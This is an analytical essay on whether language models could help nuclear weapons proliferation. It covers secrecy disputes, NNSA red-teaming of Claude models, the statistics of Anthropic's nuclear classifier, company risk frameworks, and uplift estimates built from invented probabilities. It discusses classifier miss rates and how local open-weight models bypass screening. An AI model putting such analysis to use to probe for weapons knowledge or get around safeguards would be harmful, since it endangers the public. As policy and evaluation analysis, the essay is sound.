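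The established powers have very different amounts of test data. The United States conducted 1,030 tests. The Arms Control Association counts 715 for the Soviet Union, 210 for France, 45 each for Britain and China, three for India and two for Pakistan. Later tests usually teach less than earlier ones, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* points out, so the value of the data does not grow in proportion to the number of tests. The expert interviewed in Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says* thinks the United States understands its weapons better now than when it was testing them, because its computer models based on the old data are so good. A country with two or three tests could not build such models from its own results.

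The case of Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist who copied secret files equivalent to about 400,000 pages onto portable tapes, led to a rare public argument about what codes and data would be worth to someone else. In their joint *Statement for the Record* to the Senate, Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh (2000) defended their decision to prosecute. They quoted testimony from Younger, a Los Alamos expert, that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands.

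A week later, John Richter, who had held security clearances since 1958, gave senators nearly the opposite opinion in *Opening Statement* (Richter, 2000). He called the codes "only slightly classified", since some of the physics in them dated from the 17th century. He considered the files that described particular American weapons truly secret, but doubted that another nuclear power would want to copy them. He compared them to part of a recipe for an elaborate dish. A cook would also need a kitchen, the ingredients and much skill, and someone who can already broil a steak has little reason to try. He thought building weapons the American way without tests would be risky and expensive folly.

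Younger and Richter differed less than their quotations suggest. Younger assumed that the files had reached "someone that knew how to use them", and Richter was thinking mainly of mature nuclear powers that had settled on their own designs. Neither description quite fits a country with a working fission bomb, competent physicists and hardly any test results. Such a country might have enough skill to use the files and still need them badly. Richter's objection about copying a weapon without tests still applies, but the country could use the data to check its own calculations.

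### Kenneth Ford's memoir

In 2015 a disagreement about thermonuclear secrets became public because Kenneth Ford refused to accept the government's judgement. Ford had interrupted his graduate studies in 1950 to work on the first hydrogen bomb, and later became director of the American Institute of Physics. While he was researching a memoir, a Department of Energy historian suggested that he submit it for review. An official first replied, "Our team is quite taken with your manuscript," but added that there were some concerns, according to a letter quoted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

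The concerns covered 60 passages, each from a few words to a few paragraphs long, which together made up about a tenth of the book. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Kenneth Ford* (2015), Ford said that cutting them would have destroyed the book. He received the full list in November 2014 and answered every item in December. By January the two sides had nothing left to discuss, and he went ahead. His publisher, World Scientific, was nervous but agreed after a small change to the contract.

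Ford argued that some passages described events from before or after he had access to secrets, and that others repeated what people with clearances had already published or ideas that many writers had discussed. He also said that one detail was visible in an unclassified photograph Los Alamos had given him. He wrote in the book that nothing in it could help another country build a hydrogen bomb.

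The department did not explain its objections publicly, but Wellerstein (2015), in *H-bomb headaches*, offered a plausible account. He was not a neutral observer, since he had helped Ford find unclassified sources, and nothing he saw in the text seemed to him still secret. But reviewers have to check a manuscript against official guides, which permit only a few very general statements about thermonuclear weapons. They cannot approve a sentence just because it has been in print for twenty years, and only someone more senior can change an outdated guide.

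Wellerstein also thought it mattered who was speaking. In 1950 *Scientific American* ran an article on the hydrogen bomb by Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to weapons work, and then one by Hans Bethe, who knew the secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission had several banal passages removed from Bethe's article, including a basic point that Ridenour had made a month earlier. Because Bethe was an insider, a rival might have inferred from his version that Los Alamos had found no easier way.

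This argument answers Ford's claim that many writers had discussed an idea well, since Ford could confirm what they had only guessed. If another insider had already published the same thing, the argument is a poor reply, because that insider had already confirmed it. When Ford wrote about events outside his period of access, he may have relied on public sources, but a reader could not always tell.

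In *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections*, the Federation of American Scientists saw no bad faith in the Department of Energy's requests. It noted that officials had not tried to compel Ford or stop the book, whereas they had tried to stop *The Progressive*. The federation gave great weight to Ford's scientific opinion. But Congress has left the legal question of what counts as Restricted Data to the department, so a passage could be classified even if Ford was right that it was harmless. The dispute also made the memoir a bestseller in its field.

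### Does the secrecy still cost anyone time?

The case for secrecy is that it still delays a new nuclear state and forces it to test more. A country working without the secret information will pursue some unproductive approaches, and it needs nuclear explosions to check its conclusions. Tests are expensive, and other countries usually detect them. CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), which summarizes an official inquiry into Chinese espionage, reports that stolen American information had probably accelerated China's work on future weapons by helping it avoid less promising approaches. Keeping such information secret presumably slows a country's work.

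Richter and others argue that secrecy mostly protects information that capable states would rediscover anyway. Five countries built thermonuclear weapons within 24 years of their first fission tests, and China did so when the open press offered almost no help. Wellerstein doubts that statements like those in Ford's book will decide whether any future country gets such weapons. The five-country record is biased, though, because the table includes only countries that succeeded and would omit a government that gave up after years of false starts.

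Separating general ideas from test results makes the two positions easier to reconcile. The history suggests that a well-supported group of physicists can find the ideas, so keeping them secret probably delays such a group very little. But a country can rediscover the test results only by setting off its own nuclear explosions, which was easier for a government to contemplate in the 1960s than it is now. Secrecy about data, validated codes and tested designs therefore probably still matters, even if much of the secrecy about the history of the hydrogen bomb does not.

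Better evidence would come from comparing how many tests programmes needed, and how long they pursued mistaken approaches, with and without stolen information. Researchers could also repeat Livermore's experiment for advanced weapons, using two equally able teams and giving only one access to secrets. The results of either study would almost certainly be classified. An official who named the fact that had saved a country the most time would tell every other country what to look for. Reno and Freeh said that in the Lee case, prosecutors would have had to reveal more secrets in court to rebut the claim that the files were already public.

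Even access to classified information may not show how much espionage helped China's weapons program. The inquiry into Chinese espionage drew on weapon designers from the American laboratories and on the most sensitive intelligence available, and a separate panel of experts agreed with its findings. The inquiry listed espionage, conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and China's own research as sources of Chinese progress, and concluded that the contribution of each "cannot be determined". The Carnegie Endowment (1999), a foreign policy research institute, commented that the answer might never be known. Whatever China learned, it still tested its own version of one American design between 1992 and 1995, according to an American official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China's Nuclear Threat*.

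## Government and company tests of language models

An AI company cannot easily check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because its staff would have to know the secrets to recognise them. Weapon scientists would recognise them but are not allowed to tell the company which answers were right. In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the NNSA, which runs the American nuclear weapons programme, began working together on this problem.

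### Testing in a top secret environment

NNSA staff "red teamed" the models in a top secret environment, meaning they tried to get dangerous information out of them. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in such a setting before. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that the staff had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to end in February 2025.

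The testers needed a secure setting because their questions could reveal as much as the answers. Someone who knows how a weapon works will ask about the points that matter and press harder when an answer is nearly right. On an ordinary public service, the company would have a record of these exchanges. Livermore had a similar worry when it required written questions and answers in the Nth Country Experiment.

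In October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would continue under the next president. This partnership continued, and after about a year of testing the two sides began to build a safeguard.

### What is public about the results

The public knows which models the NNSA tested in the pilot and roughly when, but not how they performed. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The decision to build a safeguard doesn't reveal the findings either, because the NNSA may have seen worrying answers or may just have wanted protection in place before a more capable model came out.

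Officials have a good reason to keep the details secret. If they announced that a model had described part of a weapon correctly, anyone could ask it the same question and trust the answer. But the government could probably publish a short verdict on a whole model without this risk. Livermore treated the success of the Nth Country Experiment as unclassified, but no one has published a similar verdict on Claude. A verdict from the pilot would be out of date by now, since Anthropic released both models in 2024 and has replaced them several times.

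### From risk indicators to a classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had developed with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The classifier is an AI system that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. It is meant to flag weapons development but not discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

To build the classifier, Anthropic needed to know what worried the NNSA. The agency used its red teaming to write a list of risk indicators at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. This avoided the dilemma that Norris Bradbury described in 1946, because indicators can describe the kind of conversation that deserves attention without revealing which answers are correct. But leaving out the secrets makes the list less precise, so it cannot help a classifier tell a dangerous answer from a confident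 mistake.

The classifier then had to be tested, but Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share classified information. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

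### How much the test figures show

In preliminary tests on these artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning ones and never labelled a benign prompt as concerning. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* pointed out that the classifier had therefore labelled 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations as benign. The article had at first said that benign conversations were labelled harmful, and had to be corrected. The difference matters because passing a harmful conversation could mean missing a possible bomb-maker, while flagging a benign one could put a student under suspicion.

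The three figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning. All the errors were missed prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8 percent must equal 5.2 percent of the concerning share, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 0.73. A classifier that labelled every prompt as concerning would have scored about 73 percent on the same test, which makes 96.2 percent a little less impressive than it sounds.

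If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. By the usual statistical standard, a perfect score on 80 benign prompts is consistent with a false positive rate of up to almost 4 percent, and a classifier with a 1 percent rate would get a perfect score more than 40 percent of the time. This uncertainty hardly matters in a test where most prompts are concerning, but it matters a great deal in real use, where few conversations are. Suppose the classifier screens 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are concerning, and detects 95 of those.

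| False positive rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 | 999 | 9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 95 | 100 | 49 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 95 | 10 | 90 percent |

The test was much too small to show which row is closest to the truth. Its prompts were also easier than real conversations because, as Anthropic acknowledged, they were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, whereas real ones often fall into grey areas. Since the company refined the system between rounds of testing, the final score may partly reflect adjustments to prompts of that kind.

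Anthropic tried the classifier on some of Claude's traffic and found that it worked well there too, but published no figures. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly recognised them as harmless. This is a sensible way to correct false alarms, but it can't catch conversations that the classifier missed.

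Anthropic's evidence that the classifier also catches real problems is that it flagged prompts from the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. The red teamers were not trying to evade it, and their deliberately concerning prompts were probably closer to the test set than to what a cautious weapon designer would write.

### A risky question and a useful answer

A classifier identifies conversations that look like weapons development, but even a perfect one would not measure how much the model helped. A conversation would look much the same whether the model refused to answer, repeated a textbook or made something up. And a harmless-looking question about metallurgy might get an answer that saves a skilled person a month of work. To measure help, somebody has to assess the answers and compare them with what the user could have found without the model.

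Anthropic has experts test how much its models could help with biological and chemical weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes the two models' abilities and risks. For the report, experts worked through attack scenarios, generally with a version of the model that lacked the usual safeguards. They scored its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insights of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The answers are evidently hard to assess even when experts are free to discuss them.

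Another exercise in the system card resembles the Nth Country Experiment more closely. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialists, and the best team without a specialist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

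No one has published a nuclear equivalent. The organisers would need weapon designers to grade the work, as Livermore did, and what the participants wrote might become Restricted Data as they wrote it. The biologists' exercise avoided some of the danger by using a defensive task that needed similar skills. It's harder to think of a harmless task that would test the ability to design a bomb and little else.

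### Khlaaf's objection

In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article, Gault (2025) asked whether the company's safeguards would work. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, doubts that the classifier protects anyone. According to the institute, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier has nothing to guard.

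If she is right, the NNSA's tests are also less informative than they seem. A model may reveal nothing sensitive because its safeguards are good or because it never learned anything sensitive, and the company would get the credit in either case. Her objection is strongest for material that only a weapons programme has, such as test data, checked computer codes and the drawings of a proven warhead. A model trained on public text could not reproduce these unless someone had leaked them.

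But after so many mistaken releases, it isn't safe to assume that public text contains no secrets. A developer that trains a model on text from the whole internet may have unknowingly included some Restricted Data, along with a larger amount of speculation and error.

The other reply is that a designer may not need the secrets, since the three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment worked without them. If a model can do some of the work they did, such as finding the relevant publications and checking them by calculation, it can help even if its training data contained nothing secret. The claim that a model is only as good as its training data has also become less convincing since 2025. Anthropic reports that its September 2026 models are better than their predecessors at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning, which is closer to what the physicists did than to looking things up.

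This reply has limits too, because a model that combines public statements about weapons has no weapon designer to correct it. So Khlaaf is probably right about advanced weapons, where the missing information comes from nuclear tests, but less likely to be right about a crude fission bomb. Neither her argument nor the classifier can show how much a model would add even for a crude bomb.

The classifier may be useful even if the model's answers are all wrong, because a person who keeps asking for help building a bomb is worth noticing. Its purpose would then be to find dangerous people rather than to keep information from them. Any justification for it would have to rest on that purpose and account for the harm to innocent users whose conversations it flags.

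### Nuclear weapons in the companies' frameworks

The large AI companies publish frameworks that list the catastrophic dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They no longer agree on whether to include nuclear weapons.

| Framework | Date | Treatment of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 2025 | Covered by its weapons thresholds |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | February 2026 | No threshold |
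| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | A subject for research, without a threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 | Part of a joint category with chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. In May 2025 its thresholds still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. It lists "weapons development" among several fields that AI might greatly accelerate, but states that for now the company will test only for the acceleration of AI research.

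Anthropic has since revised the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. The change in emphasis has lasted. *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the three dangers that Anthropic analysed in its August 2026 risk report: misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The September system card has long chapters on biology and hacking and none on nuclear weapons.

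The rewritten policy gives no reason for leaving nuclear weapons out. One likely reason is that the first of the new thresholds concerns people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, and advice cannot get them fissile material such as plutonium. Another likely reason is that Anthropic cannot properly test for the danger itself and has the NNSA to do it. Both are reasonable, but the first doesn't apply to a government with a reactor, the kind of user the March 2025 threshold was meant to cover. Leaving the category out also means the company has made no public commitment to report on it.

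OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Its first framework, from 2023, tracked nuclear risk along with the risks from the other weapons, but in April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other things, it is plausible, measurable, and made significantly worse by AI. OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could measure nuclear risk. In system cards from early 2025, it reported testing its models on nuclear questions using only unclassified information, and conceded that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's help.

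Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 kept nuclear weapons in the joint category. This commitment is formally broader, but a single result for four kinds of weapon doesn't show how closely anyone examined the nuclear part. The differences between the companies may therefore be smaller than they appear in the table. None of the companies can tell from its own tests whether its model has reached a real design secret.

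### Government access before release

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice.

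The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has a key role in the testing. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The NSA's expertise is in codes and computer networks, which suggests that the programme is more concerned with hacking than with nuclear weapons. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons would require the weapon designers, who work for the Energy Department, or people they had trained.

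Thirty days is also short for such a test. The NNSA spent about a year on red teaming before it had indicators to share. In a month, testers can put a prepared set of questions to a new model and compare its answers with the previous model's, but they can't find out what a capable group could do with the model over a long project. The government would have to study that with earlier models and hope that the results applied to the new one.

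The public learns very little about these tests. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described safety measures that the administration was working out with companies in secret, while members of Congress criticised its "ad-hoc" approach. Secrecy about the nuclear questions is easy to defend, but naming the companies that take part or the agencies that do the testing would not reveal any weapon design.

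According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the administration also sought to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British government's testers got them, "because they're American companies". For nuclear weapons there could be a better reason, since a foreign tester could learn an American secret from a model that reveals it. But that reason would apply less to Britain than to almost any other country, because Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear weapon information under a treaty since 1958.

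## How much a language model adds

The usual measure of how much a language model would help somebody build a weapon is marginal uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from using the model, compared with using only the other resources available to them. Testing a model for secrets does not measure this increase. An estimate of it has to specify the person, the task and the other resources.

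### The baseline

A language model adds less for a physicist with a good library, able colleagues and a fast computer than for someone working alone, because that physicist already has a fair chance of solving a hard problem. The baseline for measuring what a model adds also changes over time. The Livermore team in 1964 had a technical library, while people today also have search engines and last year's language models, some of which anyone can download.

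A company that compares its new model with the models already available will usually find a small uplift. Even if each finding is correct, ten releases that each raised a group's chance of success by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent. Comparing a model with its competitors is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release it, but a government that wants to know how much easier weapons work has become needs an older baseline, such as a library and a search engine.

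### Kinds of help

Judging by the Livermore physicists' own account, help finding sources is probably the least valuable to trained people, because the team found plenty in the library and search engines have since made that work much faster. Help understanding sources seems more valuable, because the team had nobody authoritative to ask and a model answers at once, though not always correctly.

Checking a calculation doesn't catch every error, because a correct calculation can still answer the wrong question, and the person who chose the question is badly placed to notice. The Livermore team lacked this kind of criticism, so a model that could reliably find faults in a plan would have been more useful to them than one that could recite documents.

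Replacing a scarce expert helps a group even more, because the group then has one fewer person to find, persuade and trust. A model might do some of a missing specialist's theoretical and programming work, but it can't machine a part or notice by feel that a tool is wearing out.

### Design as a share of the labour

Livermore's design took three person-years. The laboratory's estimate for the rest of the programme included some 400 staff for the weapon complex and several hundred more for plutonium production. A cautious assumption of 300 people working for five years gives 1,500 person-years for that remaining work. A language model that did the entire design would therefore save about 0.2 percent of the programme's labour.

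A language model might not save any time. If a government needs five years to build its plants, and its designers would otherwise finish the design in three years during construction, finishing it in three months would not produce the first bomb any sooner.

This argument makes design look trivial partly because it counts all person-years equally, though plant operators may be much easier for a country to hire than good physicists. It also assumes that the model helps only with design. If a model saved 5 percent of everyone's work (another invented figure), the programme would save 75 person-years, 25 times the whole design effort. Routine help with engineering and planning could be more useful to a state than help with bomb physics, and most of it would look like ordinary industrial work.

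Experts disagree about whether a lack of knowledge is a serious obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons. Jeff Kaplow, a former CIA analyst of nuclear programmes, wrote the 2025 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons* with Ryan Musto. In a February 2026 talk on the chapter, he described a lack of nuclear engineering knowledge as one of the biggest obstacles, according to The Flat Hat's *AI Club hosts Professor Kaplow for talk on future of nuclear weapons*. He thought AI could in theory fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its January 2026 update that the main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge.

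They seem to concern different actors. A state needs a great deal of engineering knowledge to make its own material, so the two obstacles are partly the same for a state, whereas a thief needs to get past guards and locks.

### Why a small share can still matter

A project can fail at a step that takes little labour. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has a 1 percent chance of obtaining fissile material, a 50 percent chance of producing a sound design if it gets the material, and a 30 percent chance of building a working device if it has both. Its chance of success is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15 percent.

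If a model raises the chance of a sound design to 90 percent, the chance of success rises by only 0.12 percentage points, to 0.27 percent. That is about one more success in every 830 attempts, but it is also 1.8 times the original risk. Both descriptions are accurate, and people can choose between them to play the danger up or down. A near doubling deserves attention even from a very low base, because the event could destroy the centre of a city.

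By the same numbers, protecting the material would do the most good. Raising the chance of getting material from 1 to 2 percent would double the risk, which is more than the model does by adding 40 percentage points to the chance of getting the design right. Halving the chance of getting material from 1 to 0.5 percent would more than cancel the model's effect, bringing the chance of success down to 0.135 percent. A perfect design could at most double this group's chance of success, while the chance of getting material could rise much further.

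After its 2025 workshops on theft and sabotage, the Frontier Model Forum similarly suggested that stress-testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites might be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do. The forum represents AI companies, which have an obvious interest in that advice, but the arithmetic supports it. Models could also affect the first number by helping attackers plan, though workshop participants expected AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones.

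The calculation holds the number of attempts fixed. If models also made the work look easier and twice as many groups tried, the total risk would be 3.6 times what it was. Past behaviour gives some reason to doubt that so many more groups would try. Experts interviewed for Bajema and Zarka's *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025) pointed out that most violent groups, and many states, prefer methods they already know.

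### A state, a group with stolen material and an amateur

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for Bajema and Zarka's year-long study. They reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, sent out a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and held a forecasting workshop. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. Respondents broadly agreed that over the next five to ten years AI would be "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected it to help people who already have expertise and resources much more than it helps beginners.

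Whether that is right depends on how one measures help. The table applies the earlier calculation to three kinds of user, again with invented probabilities.

| | State with a nuclear industry | Group with stolen material | Lone amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having material | 60% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Chance of a sound design, without and with a model | 95%, 98% | 50%, 90% | 2%, 20% |
| Chance of building it | 80% | 30% | 1% |
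| Chance of success, without and with a model | 45.6%, 47.0% | 15%, 27% | 2 and 20 in 100 million |
| Risk compared with no model | 1.03 times | 1.8 times | 10 times |

The amateur gets by far the largest relative uplift but remains harmless. A study that recruited only beginners and reported only ratios could therefore produce an alarming result, even though its subjects would never obtain plutonium. Several experts in Bajema and Zarka also said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

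The group with stolen material gains the most in absolute terms, 12 percentage points. It has already overcome the obstacle that stops amateurs, getting the material, and it can't spend years on a design while the police are looking for it. In a 2003 interview quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Selden, one of the Livermore designers, said a terrorist group could certainly make a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. A model would presumably reduce the technical skill required somewhat. The 2025 study contains little about groups that already have material, because it treats acquiring material as the fundamental barrier and generally discusses non-state groups together.

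A language model barely changes a state's chance of eventual success, since the state can hire physicists. It might help the state succeed sooner, with fewer people or less visible activity. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help countries new to nuclear weapons more than established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs.

The survey is limited as evidence because it collected opinions, mostly from people in the United States and allied countries. The published summary reports that "most" respondents agreed with a statement but gives no percentages. The study also assumes that a model can be no better than its training data and that public models often make things up. Both assumptions were more reasonable in September 2025 than they are now, and the study warned that its assessment could change quickly.

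### Hidden programmes

A state that can work with fewer people and smaller buildings is harder to catch. Allison and Herzog (2025) modelled this mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They gave the technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme a score of 20 and those that help others detect it a score of 50, then let both grow for ten years. The hiding technologies include 3D printing as well as AI, and they improve smoothly before levelling off. Detection improves in occasional jumps, as it has after past scandals. In the model, the chance of detection falls as the hiding technologies get further ahead, but never below 10 percent.

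The model then gives the expected number of secret attempts that go undetected within ten years. In one version, more states are tempted to try once hiding an attempt becomes much easier.

| Scenario | Doubling time of the hiding technologies | Undetected attempts | Undetected attempts if more states are tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.36 |
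| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 1.44 |

A large early investment in detection cuts the first figure to almost zero and the second from 0.26 to 0.13. The third falls only slightly, to 0.39.

All of these results follow from assumed inputs. Allison and Herzog gave each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret programme, which makes 0.5 attempts per decade regardless of technology. The first column of results therefore shows only the share of those attempts that would escape detection: roughly a third, a half and four-fifths. The seven-month doubling time comes from a trend in AI capabilities, and nobody has shown that the ability to conceal a factory improves at the same rate. They call the model a way to structure analysis and do not offer it as a forecast. It supports their advice to invest in detection early, but it does not measure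 how much a language model helps a designer.

### Physics ability in late 2026

Recent tests give firmer evidence about what models can do in physics, although none concerned weapons. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given web search and the ability to write programs but no hints, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. The best model scored above 95 percent.

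Cutting off internet access made little difference in the first test, where GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems without it. Chandra and colleagues concluded that the leading models have memorised large parts of the research literature. Finding sources and explaining them are therefore no longer fully separate tasks, because the user may never need to see the source.

Older benchmarks had made models look much weaker, largely because the tests were faulty. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere examined 308 apparent mistakes from six sets of physics questions and found that only 19 were the models' fault. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers or bad marking. The team corrected the tests where it could and dropped some questions. An open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol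 on two of the three corrected sets that experts had written from scratch.

| Corrected test | GPT-5.6-Sol | Kimi K3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics (general) | 78.7% | 72.8% |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and liquids) | 87.2% | 84.2% |
| CritPt (research-level, many fields) | 87.5% | 66.7% |

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. Judging by the CritPt scores, the gap may be longer in hard physics. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, two open-weight models solved only 27 and 21 of the 50 problems with web access, though one was a smaller, faster version. Even a one-year lag would be short compared with a weapons programme. Once people run a model on their own computers, no company's classifier screens their conversations, so a company's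 safeguards mainly delay access to a given level of ability.

These results weaken the 2025 expert study's points about theory, but not those about material and workshops. They also don't transfer directly to weapon design, because every test problem had a definite answer that somebody already knew. Chandra and colleagues describe theirs as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result with known methods. When the Yale-led team gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents did not fully solve any of them. That failure matters less for a first fission bomb, which many countries have already built, than for an advanced weapon whose designers also need secret test results.

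### Would the pool of designers grow?

James Frank, who coordinated the Livermore experiment, placed its three physicists in the top quartile of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done it. If a model let physicists in the top half do the same work, the number of qualified physicists would double. The effect would be larger for a team that recruited three physicists at random and needed all of them to be qualified, since the chance of that would rise from 1 in 64 to 1 in 8.

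Livermore did not try the experiment with weaker physicists, so nobody knows whether the cut-off was ever where Frank put it. Models also supply some qualities of a strong physicist better than others. They supply wider knowledge than any individual has and calculate at least as well as most specialists, but independent research also takes judgement about what to work on. Chandra and colleagues report from their own experience, without having tested it, that current agents are poor at choosing worthwhile problems and at moving from a problem that proves too hard to a related one that is simpler but just as interesting.

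A crude fission design probably requires less of this judgement than original research does, because the designers know that the goal is possible. Language models have therefore probably increased the number of people with a physics education who could produce one. There is much less reason to think that models have done the same for people without that education, who would have to judge answers they do not understand.

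### Recognising a wrong answer

Even a very accurate model makes mistakes that matter in a long project. Suppose a project needs 20 separate calculations and nobody checks them. If each has a 98 percent chance of being right, all 20 will be right about 67 percent of the time. At 92 percent, that falls to 19 percent. The 98 and 92 percent rates come from the hard problems in the test by Chandra and colleagues, so a model would presumably do better on easier work. The user still wouldn't know which answers to distrust.

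Asking a model the same question again catches random slips but not mistakes that it makes every time. Ansari and colleagues found several such mistakes. In one problem about sodium light, all four of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts used a wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded. In another, all four applied a correct principle where it did not apply. A user who took agreement between attempts as confirmation would have become more confident in a wrong answer. Checking the numbers is not enough either. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a matching number does not prove that the argument behind it is valid.

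Bajema and Zarka warn that users without expertise may be unable to tell accurate guidance from error. Better models make fewer errors, but the ones they make are harder to notice. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert, such as using a formula for five dimensions in a problem with four. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems, and its mistakes were subtle. Experts can also be wrong. The testers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the specialists who had set the problems had made the errors.

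In harmless areas of physics, people can settle such disputes by publishing and arguing. Weapon designers with access to test data may not tell an outsider which side is right, so a group with a model could end up, like the Livermore team before its review, with a design it believed in but could not reliably check.

### An experiment that could measure uplift

The most direct test would repeat the Livermore experiment with many teams. A weapons laboratory would recruit physicists of different abilities, give them security clearances and assign them at random to teams with or without a model. All the teams would have the same library and search tools, and the model would run on isolated computers. Weapon designers would grade the results without knowing which teams had used it. Comparing the weaker physicists with the stronger ones would show whether the model had increased the number of people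 who could design a weapon.

An experiment comparing teams with and without a language model would need about 20 teams in each group to distinguish reliably between success rates of 50 and 90 percent, by the usual statistical standards. If each team needed as much work as Livermore's, the experiment would take 120 person-years, and the model would be long out of date by the end. Shorter tasks, such as finding a planted mistake in a calculation, would give quicker answers about particular kinds of help.

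No such trial appears to be public. One reason is that the teams' designs would legally be Restricted Data, as Livermore's were. Another is that AI companies lack the secret information they would need to design the test or decide what result should worry them. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same difficulty for tests on nuclear security. The government could still publish a single ratio, which would reveal no more about weapons than Livermore's announcement that its experiment had succeeded. Officials might hesitate to publish a high ratio, because it would show people who want to build a weapon that the model could help them.

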